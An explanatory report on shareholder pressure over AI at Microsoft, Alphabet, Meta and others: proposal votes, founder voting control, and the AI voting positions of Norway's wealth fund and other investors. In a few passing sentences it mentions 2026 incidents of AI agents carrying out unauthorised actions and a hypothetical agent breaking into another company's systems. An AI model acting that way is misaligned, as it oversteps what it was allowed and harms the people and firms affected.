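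On 25 September Microsoft announced that some of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage and AI services had broken its terms of service. It disabled the subscriptions involved but continued to do business with the ministry. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the Israeli military has at least 635 active subscriptions.

In the October proxy statement, the board nevertheless opposed the proposal. It argued that Microsoft already assessed human rights risks, reported on them and submitted to independent checks, and it cited the company's response to the Guardian's report as proof of its commitment. Two weeks later, Microsoft told staff about a new channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they wished, about how customers and colleagues used its technology. It was also working to strengthen its review of sensitive contracts before signing them. Microsoft published this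 message in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) because it related to the proposal.

Shareholders voted on the proposal on 5 December 2025, and 26.3 per cent of the votes were in favour. The filers owned a tiny fraction of the 1.34 billion shares voted for it, so large institutions must have supported it.

Some investors objected to the request itself. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, welcomed the defeat of the request, which it regarded as part of a campaign to boycott Israel, according to ADL (2025). The request covered all customers and named no country, although much of the argument for it concerned Gaza. Other Jewish investors supported it, and members of the Jewish Investor Network helped file the 2026 version.

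### The June 2026 report

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published a five-page summary of the second review. The summary confirmed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure to store the recordings and described some planned improvements, including closer management of employees' security clearances in certain countries.

The filers welcomed the summary as a rare example of openness but still found it inadequate. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) complains that

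- the central finding had been public since September 2025,
- the summary dealt with one contract and left out how the investigators had worked,
- Microsoft accepted no responsibility and offered no remedy to the people affected, and
- most of the improvements had been under way before the 2025 vote.

The second complaint seems the strongest. Shareholders had asked whether Microsoft's checks worked across all its customers, and an account of one failure can't show this. The filers' objection that Microsoft still can't see what customers do with software on their own servers is weaker. A report would not change that, and many customers would object to such monitoring. Microsoft could still describe which buyers it screens and what it does about uses it cannot observe.

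### Investors, journalists and employees

Microsoft says the Guardian prompted the second review, which led the company to withdraw services. The filers agree that journalists, not the company's due diligence, discovered the misuse. Investors had filed their proposal weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that it led Microsoft to look at the recordings again. The investors had not asked the company to cut off any customer.

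Employees probably had more influence than investors on the new reporting channel. They had raised the alarm for more than a year, and some had protested on Microsoft's campus. Microsoft presented the channel as a lesson from the surveillance case. But the proposal did put the message to staff on the public record a month before the vote, when Microsoft had good reason to show shareholders that it was already acting.

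Investors most plausibly influenced the scope of the second review. It began with the Guardian's allegations, but by October 2025 Covington was also examining Microsoft's due diligence more broadly, and the company had promised to publish the firm's recommendations. That came close to what the filers had requested in July. But the review might have widened anyway, because a law firm investigating a failure would naturally ask why the usual checks had missed it.

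Effects of the vote itself are harder to find. Before shareholders voted, Microsoft had already withdrawn the services, created the reporting channel and promised to publish its findings. The work on security clearances appears to have come after the vote, but it seems to have resulted from Covington's advice. Private talks between Microsoft and large investors may have achieved more, though neither side has published an account of any results.

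### The vote on 8 December 2026

The same request is on the ballot again, with almost no change in wording (IPJC, 2026). The filers' combined holdings have risen to more than $300 million, nearly four times the previous year's total. The number of filers hardly changed, so larger holders probably joined.

The filers now focus more on the United States. They cite reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Microsoft says it doesn't believe the agency uses the service for mass surveillance. The filers also warn that a complaint against the company under European data protection law could lead to fines.

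The board recommends voting against all four proposals on the ballot, according to AktienCheck. One would separate the roles of chair and chief executive, both of which Satya Nadella holds. The results are pending.

The outcome will affect what investors can file next. If SEC rules stay as they are and the proposal on data operations in conflict zones counts as the same subject as before, it needs 25 per cent of the vote for investors to be able to file it again. It won 27.5 per cent last year, and another fall of the same size would put it below that threshold. The due diligence request needs only 15 per cent if the 2025 vote was its first. Microsoft has agreed to keep its current ownership requirements for filers through 2027 whatever the SEC decides, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

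## Why can outside shareholders not win a vote at Alphabet or Meta?

Outside shareholders can't win a vote at Alphabet or Meta because the founders own shares that carry ten votes each. Glass Lewis calculates that Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.9 per cent of the votes at Alphabet's 2026 meeting, and that founders held 60.8 per cent at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive. The founders own less than 20 per cent of each company's economic value. But the AI proposals of 2026 would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most outside shareholders opposed them too.

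### How ten-vote shares work

Alphabet has three classes of share. Class A shares trade on the stock market and carry one vote each. Class B shares don't trade and carry ten votes each, and Alphabet's directors and executives own 92 per cent of them. Class C shares trade but carry no votes. Alphabet had 5.8 billion class A shares and 836 million class B shares in April 2026, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The class B shares carried about 8.4 billion votes, 59 per cent of the total.

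Alphabet pays its staff in class C shares, so it can issue new stock without weakening the founders' control. In June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million of these shares for the staff plan. Two investors that want equal voting, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services, say Alphabet could create class C only because insiders, whose shares carry ten votes each, outvoted the other shareholders who opposed it.

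At Alphabet, Page had 27.4 per cent of the votes in April and Brin 25.3 per cent, so neither has a majority alone. A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the votes represented at the meeting. Outside shareholders could therefore win with the help of one founder, whereas at Meta they would need Zuckerberg's.

### The 2026 results

Shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals at Meta's meeting on 27 May and all ten at Alphabet's on 5 June. The most popular AI proposal at both companies was the National Legal and Policy Center's call for a report on training data, which won 12.3 per cent of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2 per cent at Meta. The climate proposal about data centres won 7.4 per cent at Alphabet and 6.9 per cent at Meta.

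Proposals for one vote per share won much more support, with 31.2 per cent at Alphabet and 26.5 per cent at Meta. The Alphabet proposal asked the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or another period it could justify. Support at Alphabet was also about 31 per cent in 2023, according to the counts in its *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

### Estimating independent support

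Independent support is the share of votes in favour, excluding the votes of founders and other insiders. Neither company publishes results by share class, so outsiders must estimate it.

The quickest way to estimate support among outside shareholders is to assume that the founders voted against the proposal and that every other shareholder voted. At Alphabet, the founders held 52.9 per cent of the votes, leaving 47.1 per cent for everyone else. The training-data proposal won 12.3 per cent of the vote, which is about 26 per cent of the outside vote (12.3 divided by 47.1). By the same calculation, the proposal to give each share one vote had 66 per cent support among outside shareholders.

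But many outside shareholders don't vote. The 12.3 per cent is a share of the votes cast for or against, while the 52.9 per cent is a share of all votes. Alphabet's shares carried 14.18 billion votes, but holders cast only 12.32 billion for or against the training-data request. Some 1.23 billion votes weren't represented at the meeting. Brokers may not vote on such proposals without their customers' instructions, which left another 580 million votes uncast.

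A better estimate of support among other shareholders subtracts the founders' votes from the votes cast. Page and Brin had 7.48 billion votes, which leaves 4.84 billion from everyone else on the training-data request. Of these, 1.51 billion, or 31 per cent, supported it. The proposal for one vote per share received 3.85 billion of 4.87 billion, or 79 per cent.

This still assumes that the founders voted against the proposals, which is a fairly safe assumption for the AI requests. Each founder controls more than 3.5 billion votes, over twice the number cast in favor of the most popular AI request, so neither can have cast all his votes for it.

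*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's vote filing, calculates 96 per cent support for the one-vote-per-share proposal after excluding all ten-vote shares, including those that don't belong to Page or Brin. The ten-vote shares held by others carry about 878 million votes. A trust linked to John Doerr, a venture capitalist on Alphabet's board, has about 223 million of these votes, and the rest belong to people who aren't current directors or executives. Opponents of the proposal cast 8.50 billion votes. If that total includes the votes of every ten-vote share, ordinary shareholders cast only about 145 million votes against and 3.85 billion in favour.

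Support among class A shareholders was at most 96 per cent, and that figure assumes all the other ten-vote holders voted against the proposal. Nobody outside the company knows whether they did. Support was 79 per cent if none of them voted and 74 per cent if they all backed the proposal, so class A shareholders favoured equal voting by a wide margin in every case.

The table applies the three methods to the main requests. The official results leave out abstentions. The Alphabet estimates use the vote counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and the Meta estimates use Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

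| Company and request | Official result (%) | If everyone had voted (%) | Without the founders' votes (%) | Without any ten-vote shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: training data | 12.3 | 26 | 31 | 38 |
| Alphabet: AI misinformation | 9.3 | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| Alphabet: data centres and climate promises | 7.4 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Alphabet: data privacy and surveillance by customers | 6.0 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
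| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2 | 66 | 79 | 96 |
| Meta: training data | 10.2 | 26 | 33 | 33 |
| Meta: data centres and climate promises | 6.9 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Meta: chatbot conversations and advertising | 6.6 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5 | 68 | 85 | 85 |

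The last two columns match for Meta because Zuckerberg controls nearly all the ten-vote shares. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by corpgov, gives his holding as 3.419 billion votes, a figure taken from Meta's proxy statement. All the ten-vote shares represented at the meeting carried 3.423 billion votes.

Meta could remove the need to estimate independent support by publishing vote results by share class. A proposal asking it to do so received 20 per cent of the vote in 2026, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier version recorded in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. Glass Lewis describes independent support for this proposal as a near-majority, whereas corpgov puts it at 65 per cent.

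### Most outside votes went against the AI proposals

No AI proposal at either company reaches a majority by any of these methods. Outside shareholders cast about two thirds of their votes against even the most popular proposal.

The founders' votes mattered much more for the proposal for one vote per share than for those on AI. If Brin alone had switched sides, that proposal would have passed with about 60 per cent. The training-data request would still have failed, with about 44 per cent, even if Page had backed it with all his shares.

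Some shareholders drew the same distinction. Brewin Dolphin, a British wealth manager, voted for equal voting at Alphabet but against the requests on climate and water. But several European investors said before the meeting that they would support the request for the climate report, according to PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*. One of them, the Italian manager Anima, wanted to judge whether Alphabet was likely to meet its emissions commitments.

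Outside support for the training-data request was still higher than at Microsoft, where the same request won 13 per cent in December 2025. Microsoft had lobbied its large investors on the subject, which may explain part of the gap. Some shareholders of Alphabet and Meta may also use these proposals to protest against founder control. They risk little by voting for a proposal that can't pass, so they might be more cautious if their votes decided the outcome.

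Founder control can also keep a subject off future ballots. The training-data request had its second vote at both companies in 2026. Nearly a third of the outside votes supported it, but it fell short of 15 per cent of the total, so both companies may refuse it until 2030. The climate request at Alphabet is in the same position. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* wrongly concludes that the two requests can return in 2027, because it applies the 15 per cent threshold to the third vote instead of the second. The proposal for one vote per share passed the highest threshold, 25 per cent, at both companies.

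Outside shareholders can't decide director elections either. John Elkann kept his seat on Meta's board with 83 per cent of the vote, but corpgov estimates that he would have had about 45 per cent without Zuckerberg's votes. He missed more meetings than most of his colleagues, which may have lost him support. At Alphabet, 81 per cent approved executive pay in an advisory vote, but only an estimated 41 per cent did when all the ten-vote shares are excluded. Alphabet holds that vote every three years, so the next is in 2029.

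### Shopify and Palantir

Two other technology companies with powerful founders faced similar proposals in 2026, and there too the filers published their own estimates of independent support.

The Canadian shareholder group SHARE asked Shopify to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. The proposal received about 14 per cent of the votes. SHARE estimates that 26.7 per cent of independent shareholders supported it, according to McLauchlan. If both figures are right, insiders cast nearly half the votes.

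In 2022 Shopify gave its co-founder and chief executive, Tobi Lütke, 40 per cent of the voting power through a special founder share, which he holds alongside his other high-vote shares. If his total is still below half, other shareholders could outvote him only by agreeing almost unanimously. On this proposal, nearly three quarters of them sided with him.

The estimate that a Palantir proposal won 56 per cent of the non-insider vote is much less certain. It presumably refers to a proposal led by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026), a congregation of Catholic nuns, for a report on how the company's products affect human rights. That proposal won 12.5 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*.

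Palantir's three founders hold 49.99 per cent of the voting power, Global Sisters Report found. If all other shareholders had voted, 12.5 per cent support overall would mean about 25 per cent support among outsiders. For outside support to reach 56 per cent, outsiders must have cast only about 22 per cent of all votes. That could happen if other insiders own many shares and many small investors didn't vote. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace removed insiders' shares of every class and assumed that all insiders voted against the proposal. They acknowledged that they didn't yet know how the largest investment firms had voted.

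If the figure is right, Palantir is an exception among these companies, because the founders would have overruled a majority of the outside votes. But the proposal concerned human rights across all of Palantir's products, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would vote on the risks of more capable AI.

### The case for founder control

Alphabet's board argues that the founders' control lets the company invest for the long term because it "insulates us from short-term pressures". The board says this made it easier to pursue large, risky projects such as the company's early work on AI. It adds that independent directors already hold management to account through an independent chair and committees without executives.

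Investors have done well under this arrangement. A $100 investment in Alphabet's class C shares at the end of 2020 was worth about $361 five years later, compared with $138 for an index of internet companies. Founder control may not have caused the gain, because Alphabet also owns a very profitable search business. NorthStar and Mercy point out that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, recommends phasing out unequal voting within seven years.

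On AI risk, the best argument for founder control is that it could protect a founder who chose restraint. Suppose Zuckerberg delayed a powerful model for a year because Meta couldn't make it safe, and profits fell. Angry investors could vote out the directors of a company like Microsoft, but at Meta, Zuckerberg could outvote all the outside shareholders. Page and Brin would have the same protection at Alphabet as long as they agreed with each other.

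Founder control protects reckless decisions as much as cautious ones. If Zuckerberg released a dangerous model against the wishes of every other shareholder, they couldn't outvote him. The value of the protection therefore depends on the founder's judgement, and he may change his mind.

So far Zuckerberg has used his freedom to spend heavily on AI. Barchart (2026) reported that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, described AI investment at the 2026 meeting as the company's highest priority for its capital. Meta had bought back no shares in the previous two quarters, although it was authorized to spend another $25 billion on buybacks. Investors who preferred to receive the cash couldn't force the company to pay it out.

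A founder who slowed down would still face pressure that the founder's votes can't block. The share price might fall, which would reduce the founder's wealth and make it harder to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. Some of them could leave for a competitor that hadn't slowed down.

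## What does Norway's sovereign wealth fund expect of companies on AI?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund expects boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to explain how their systems work, and outsiders to check them. It wants extra controls on the most dangerous systems, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down in its published position. It has been more cautious in its votes, backing requests for reports on misinformation and customer data but opposing most other AI proposals.

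### A large fund with small stakes

Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, runs the fund on behalf of the Norwegian people. The fund is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns shares in about 7,200 companies, according to ThePrint. The finance ministry requires the fund to seek the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. It must also invest responsibly, but only within that aim, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*.

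The fund's stake in any one company is small. In late 2025 it held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares, just over 1 per cent of the company (Skjeseth 2025, *Norway*). The fund says it doesn't micromanage boards, and in 2025 it voted as they recommended on 94 per cent of resolutions. It doesn't coordinate its votes with other investors.

Fund staff held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025. The fund's list of governance and sustainability topics shows 422 meetings on climate change, 84 on human rights and 16 on data privacy, but has no entry for AI. Staff may have discussed AI under other headings, but outsiders can't tell how often they raised it or what they asked for.

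### The 2023 position on responsible AI

The fund's chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Ihenacho, set out its three-part position on AI in 2023. They said AI brings great opportunities but also "severe and uncharted risks", and that companies that develop or own AI systems have a particular responsibility.

On board accountability, the fund expects a company to show that its directors oversee its AI policies and have enough expertise for the risks it runs. Those policies should follow international standards such as the OECD's AI principles, and the company should regularly update its systems for governing AI. The board must weigh using new technology to compete against the potential harm, including to society. Tangen and Ihenacho don't say when the potential harm should outweigh the commercial advantage.

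On transparency and explainability, the fund expects a company to be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its AI systems, and how they "align with human values and intent". The company should also give trusted outsiders, such as auditors or regulators, the information they need to verify a system and assess its risks. Some of this information would go only to those outsiders, so the company would not have to publish everything about a model. People should know when they are dealing with AI or looking at synthetic content, and have a way to seek redress if it harms them.

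The section on risk management comes closest to addressing the dangers of frontier AI. A company must test the limits of its systems, consider what would happen if they failed, and ensure "effective human oversight and control". Systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" need additional controls, and independent experts should regularly audit both the systems and the company's safeguards. But the fund doesn't define a severe risk or list the additional controls. A developer could claim to meet this standard by running a few extra tests before release, while a stricter reader might expect it to delay the release until the system passed them.

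The fund also favours AI regulation. Tangen and Ihenacho argue that comprehensive rules would benefit a long-term investor with holdings across the market by making markets more predictable and clarifying who is liable for harm. They note that many experts and companies have suggested an international oversight body. However, the fund doesn't lobby members of parliament or foreign governments. It responds to public consultations, but AI isn't among the subjects it lists for its 34 responses in 2025. On AI rules, it mainly encourages companies to work openly with regulators.

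Tangen and Ihenacho observed that AI was developing so fast that its risks were hard to predict and manage. They did not call for a slowdown, limits on training, or conditions for a pause. They expected their view to evolve, but the fund seems not to have revised its position by July 2026. The position therefore predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents carried out unauthorised actions.

### How the fund judges a proposal

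The fund assesses shareholder proposals in three stages, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025). It considers

- whether the issue is material to the company,
- how far the proposal would dictate what the board does, and
- what the company has already done.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposes a shareholder proposal when the company "does not appear to have significant gaps" in how it manages or reports the risk. This was its reason for most of its votes against AI proposals. To identify gaps, the fund compares the company with competitors, market standards and the fund's own published expectations. It may also give credit for improvement.

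This test works best when some companies report well and others lag. It could work badly for a new danger that the whole industry handles poorly, because a company might appear to have no significant gap by doing as much as its competitors. The fund's own expectations could correct for this, but they are vague on severe AI risks.

The table shows selected votes since 2023 on AI and closely related subjects. It doesn't cover Alphabet or Meta before 2026. Most entries come from the voting intentions that Norges Bank Investment Management publishes, usually five days before a meeting. It can't vote with shares it has lent out, so it may cast fewer votes than its holding suggests.

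| Company and year | Request | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 and 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Microsoft, 2023 and 2024 | Report on operating in countries with human rights problems | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on outside data used to train AI | Against | No significant gap |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | Against | Not a material risk |
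| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on human rights checks and customers' misuse | Against | Vote known from a press report |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on data privacy and surveillance by customers | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Audit committee oversight of AI | Against | No significant gap |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on outside data used to develop AI | Against | No significant gap |
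| Alphabet, 2026 | Reports on data centre emissions and on water use | Against both | No significant gap |
| Meta, 2026 | Assessment of chatbot data used for advertising | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on human rights checks | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on outside data used to develop AI | Against | No significant gap |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate promises | Against | No significant gap |
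| Amazon, 2023 | Outside study of its facial recognition software | For | Disclosure falls short |
| Amazon, 2023 | Report on checks on customers | Against | None |
| Amazon, 2025 | Outside assessment of board oversight of AI's human rights risks | Against | No significant gap |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on outside data used to develop AI | Against | No significant gap |
| Amazon, 2025 and 2026 | Report on data centres and climate promises | Against | No significant gap |
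| Apple, 2024 | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | For | Planned vote known from a press report |

### Do the votes match the position?

Norges Bank Investment Management's votes on misinformation fit well with the position of Tangen and Ihenacho, who name deception and misinformation among the risks that companies should guard against. The fund manager backed the misinformation request at Microsoft in 2023 and again in 2024, so it presumably thought that the company's first Responsible AI report didn't contain enough information.

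The fund's votes on training data are harder to reconcile with its position that companies should be able to explain how they trained their systems. It opposed all four requests in the table for a report on outside data. It may have thought the companies' existing reports were adequate. The requests also focused on improper use of data, which is a narrower subject than how a company trains a model.

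The clearest tension concerns oversight. The fund's position calls for board oversight and independent verification, but in 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management opposed an outside assessment of how Amazon's board oversees AI's human rights risks. A year later, it opposed making oversight of AI a formal duty of Alphabet's audit committee, even though the filers said Alphabet had removed human rights from the duties of two board committees. The fund saw no significant gap in either case.

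Both judgements may be right, but outsiders can't check them, because the fund explains both with the same standard paragraph and doesn't name the policies or reports that satisfied it. Alphabet therefore learns little from the fund's vote about what the fund would count as a gap next year.

The fund opposed the requests about data centres at three companies, even though its mandate includes a long-term goal of net zero emissions for the companies it owns. In 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management opposed the request at Amazon, where it again found no significant gap. In 2025 the fund did support a separate request for Amazon to disclose more emissions from its supply chain and products.

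The fund's votes on human rights proposals have varied by company. It opposed the 2025 request at Microsoft about human rights checks. In 2026 it supported an outside assessment of such checks at Palantir and similar requests at Meta and Alphabet. Perhaps Microsoft's decision to cut off some services and publish findings from its review persuaded the fund that no large gap remained.

The fund backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting. Two of the five concerned equal voting rights and the publication of results by share class, which the fund supports as a matter of principle. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026) interprets the fund's support for the five proposals as growing unease about how Meta is run, but principle may explain those two votes.

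So far in these records, the fund has not voted against or withheld its vote from a director over AI. At Meta, Norges Bank Investment Management withheld its vote from Elkann over attendance but supported Zuckerberg. It supported all of Alphabet's directors in 2026, and at Microsoft it opposed Nadella in 2023 and 2024 only because he is both chair and chief executive. The fund does oppose directors over other issues. In 2025 it voted against at least one director at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, 28 of them over environmental failures and seven over social ones.

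### Would it support a proposal on catastrophic risk?

The fund has not yet had to vote on a proposal about loss of control of AI. Its rules suggest that it would oppose a proposal to stop training larger models, because it rejects proposals that "impose a strategy" on a company. A request for an independent audit of a developer's safeguards against severe risks would be more likely to win its support, since the fund itself calls for regular audits. But it might still decide that the developer's published safety framework left no significant gap.

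Norges Bank Investment Management came closest to voting on the financing of a frontier developer at Tesla in November 2025, when shareholders proposed authorising the board to invest company money in xAI, then Elon Musk's separate AI company. It voted against the proposal without giving a reason. The vote is weak evidence of its view of AI risk, because Musk's role at both companies was reason enough for concern.

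If a board chose restraint on its own, the fund might well support it. The fund usually defers to boards, says it can tolerate short-term losses, and has argued that compulsory quarterly reporting encourages short-term decisions. Its deference would also help a board that chose to move fast.

### Does the fund's support sway other investors?

The fund's support had little visible effect at Alphabet. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed the 2026 proposal on customers' use of Alphabet's technology. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Fortune that the fund's backing showed this wasn't "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet". But the proposal won about half as much support as the training-data request, which the fund opposed.

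Announcing votes early could still influence some shareholders, and the proposal might have done worse without the fund. The fund is working with researchers at two institutions in Lausanne to study whether its early announcements affect results and company decisions.

### Why it backed fewer proposals in 2025

The fund supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024 (IPE, 2026). Fewer proposals reached a vote (316, down from 472), and the fund supported a smaller share of them (23 per cent, down from 34). At the 2024 rate, it would have supported about 107 proposals in 2025. By that calculation, the smaller number of proposals accounts for roughly 53 of the drop of 87, and the lower rate of support accounts for the other 34.

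The fund attributes the lower rate to weaker proposals, many of which it considered misdirected or unimportant. Five filers submitted more than a third of the sustainability proposals in the first half of 2025. Ihenacho also said that companies often received proposals with conflicting demands. The fund applies its sustainability test to conservative proposals too, such as those on viewpoint diversity, so a larger share of them would reduce its overall support even if its views stayed the same.

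Other figures suggest that the fund became more selective about shareholder proposals but still supported some. In the first half of 2025, it backed more than 80 per cent of proposals on companies' political activities. Its support for climate proposals fell to 20 per cent, from 28 per cent in the same period of 2024. IPE's *NBIM backs away from filing shareholder requests, according to AGM data* (2025) reported that the fund had also backed away from filing its own proposals.

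Critics say the fund demands more in its public statements than in its votes. Future in Our Hands, a Norwegian environmental group, examined 23 priority votes in 2025 at 12 companies developing oil and gas fields. It found that the fund had voted against directors to show disapproval in only three cases, at Petrobras, ExxonMobil and Chevron, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*. The group chose which votes to count, but its complaint doesn't depend on the quality of shareholder proposals, because the fund can oppose a director even when no shareholder has filed a proposal.

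The fund's main defence is that private talks work. It studied 59 companies that it had pressed to adopt net zero targets and found that 17 per cent had set science-based targets, a higher rate than among comparable companies it hadn't engaged with. This is some evidence of influence, although the companies it chose to approach may have been more likely to act anyway. The fund has published no similar comparison for AI.

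### Ethical exclusions and the threat to sell

Until November 2025 Norway had a formal process for removing companies from the fund on ethical grounds. The finance ministry set the rules and appointed an independent Council on Ethics, which recommended action against companies. The central bank's executive board then decided whether to exclude them or place them under observation. The rules covered products, such as tobacco, coal and certain weapons, and conduct, such as severe environmental damage or serious human rights violations.

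The fund could try to persuade a company to change before excluding it. In 2024 the executive board decided to spend up to two years pressing the French company Bolloré and its parent over labour abuses and sexual violence. After trying to engage with both companies, it excluded them in 2025. It announced ten exclusions in total that year under the old rules.

In November 2025 the government appointed a committee to review the system, and the finance ministry temporarily barred the central bank from excluding companies or placing new ones under observation. The bank may still reverse earlier decisions, and the council still monitors companies and can suggest some for engagement. The war in Gaza and the fund's Israeli investments had already made the system contentious. ThePrint reports that the fund's sale of its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, also caused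 a backlash. The committee's report was due by 15 October 2026, but searches found no account of its conclusions.

The old rules could in principle have applied to a large AI company. The Israeli military's use of Azure might have prompted a case against Microsoft, though it is uncertain whether the council would have judged the company responsible for serious human rights violations. Excluding Microsoft would have required selling shares worth more than 2 per cent of the fund.

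Past exclusions have reduced the return on the fund's benchmark share index by only about 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006. Excluding one of the largest technology companies could lower or raise the fund's return by far more, depending on how that company's shares performed.

The fund can still sell shares for financial reasons, and in 2025 it decided to sell or avoid 58 companies because of sustainability risks. It must make these decisions within limits on how far its returns may differ from its benchmark's. Selling Microsoft would use much more of that allowance than selling a small steelmaker.

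A threat to sell is therefore more credible against a small company than against Microsoft or Alphabet. Neither of those two risks a new ethical exclusion while the temporary rules last. If the fund did sell its Microsoft shares, the price might fall for a while, but the company would lose no cash.

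## How do other large investors press companies on AI?

Other large investors press companies on AI mostly in private meetings. A few pension funds have said they might vote against a director over AI, but only after an AI system has done serious harm. The largest American fund managers have published no voting rule on AI, so the most detailed requests come from pension funds and European managers, often working in coalitions.

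### The largest fund managers

None of the 25 largest American asset managers mentioned AI in its voting policy in February 2026, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from Majority Action, which campaigns on how investors vote. The 25 include the index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

BlackRock backs a shareholder proposal only if it thinks the subject is a material financial risk and the request doesn't micromanage the company. In the year to June 2026, it supported one of 318 environmental and social proposals, counting abstentions as support, according to its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). It must therefore have opposed nearly every request for a report on AI's social or environmental effects. Its usual reasons were that a proposal lacked economic merit, was too prescriptive, or concerned a risk that the company already had a process to address.

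BlackRock declined to support about 9 per cent of director elections, mainly over independence, pay, board make-up and directors with too many other posts. According to IR Impact's *A material focus* (2026), BlackRock's new guidelines show a greater readiness to vote against companies that make no progress after repeated meetings. Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) notes that BlackRock may also raise concerns about how a board oversees risks to workers, customers and communities. Either provision could lead to a vote against a director over AI, but there is no known case.

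BlackRock doesn't file proposals, nominate directors, coordinate its votes with other investors or announce its votes in advance. It says regulations limit some of these activities. Georgeson's *2026 Vanguard US Policy Updates* says Vanguard won't file proposals or nominate directors either. Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* reports that in 2026 all three managers scaled back what they expect companies to disclose about sustainability.

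The ten largest US asset managers supported shareholder proposals less than the market average in every year that *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* examined. Someone who files an AI proposal at Microsoft or Amazon therefore needs votes from managers that usually side with the board.

### What would trigger a vote

San Francisco's pension fund for city employees and Vermont's pension commission were the first US public funds to include AI in their voting policies, according to Majority Action. Both want companies to disclose how the board oversees AI and keeps its knowledge up to date. Railpen, which invests British railway workers' pensions, has a similar rule.

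The table compares these policies with those of other investors and the proxy advisers. The Glass Lewis entries come from Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026) and IR Impact's *Glass Lewis tightens US oversight of board powers* (2025). The ISS entry comes from Mondaq, and most of the rest come from Majority Action.

| Investor or adviser | May oppose a director if | May back a proposal if | Known use over AI |
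|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Governance is poor or repeated talks fail | It addresses a material financial risk without micromanaging | No director opposed |
| Vanguard, State Street | No AI rule | No AI rule | None |
| Legal & General | No trigger in its AI expectations | No trigger in its AI expectations | Planned to back a request at Apple in 2024 |
| Railpen | AI has an "egregious social impact" and governance is inadequate | It concerns AI use, board oversight, human rights, misinformation or jobs | None |
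| San Francisco | Poor oversight of AI materially harms shareholders | Not covered | None |
| Vermont | Poor oversight of AI materially affects shareholders | Not covered | None |
| CalSTRS, Connecticut | No AI rule known | No AI rule known | Meetings only |
| Glass Lewis | An AI incident and poor oversight materially harm shareholders | The company oversees or discloses a material social risk inadequately | Backed the 2024 request at Apple |
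| ISS | The company omits a proposal without SEC relief, a withdrawal or a court ruling | No AI rule known | Backed the 2024 request at Apple |

There is no known case of an investor using one of these AI rules against a director, although funds don't always publish their reasons.

San Francisco's condition for opposing a director repeats Glass Lewis's almost word for word. Both require harm to the company's own shareholders. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems could do great damage without costing its developer's shareholders much. San Francisco also says it generally won't base a vote on how a company oversees AI unless there has been a material incident.

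Railpen's rule covers harm to society, so it would apply to that case, but it too requires evidence that the harm has occurred. That makes it a poor safeguard against an accident too large to repair. Railpen's willingness to support shareholder proposals is more useful for prevention, because Railpen can back a request for information before anything goes wrong.

Legal & General wants each company to name a director or committee responsible for AI and to educate the board about AI risks at least once a year. It also wants companies with high-risk systems to consider outside assessments. These expectations are easier to check than those of Norway's fund, since a company either has named someone or hasn't.

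CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, mainly asks about AI's effects on jobs and emissions. In 2025 it met executives from 18 companies in industries such as retail, restaurants and health care to discuss AI and their workers. It also asked electric utilities and regulators about coal plants that are staying open longer as data centres use more power. Connecticut's fund is asking companies how AI affects jobs. Majority Action describes both funds' meetings as mainly a way to gather information.

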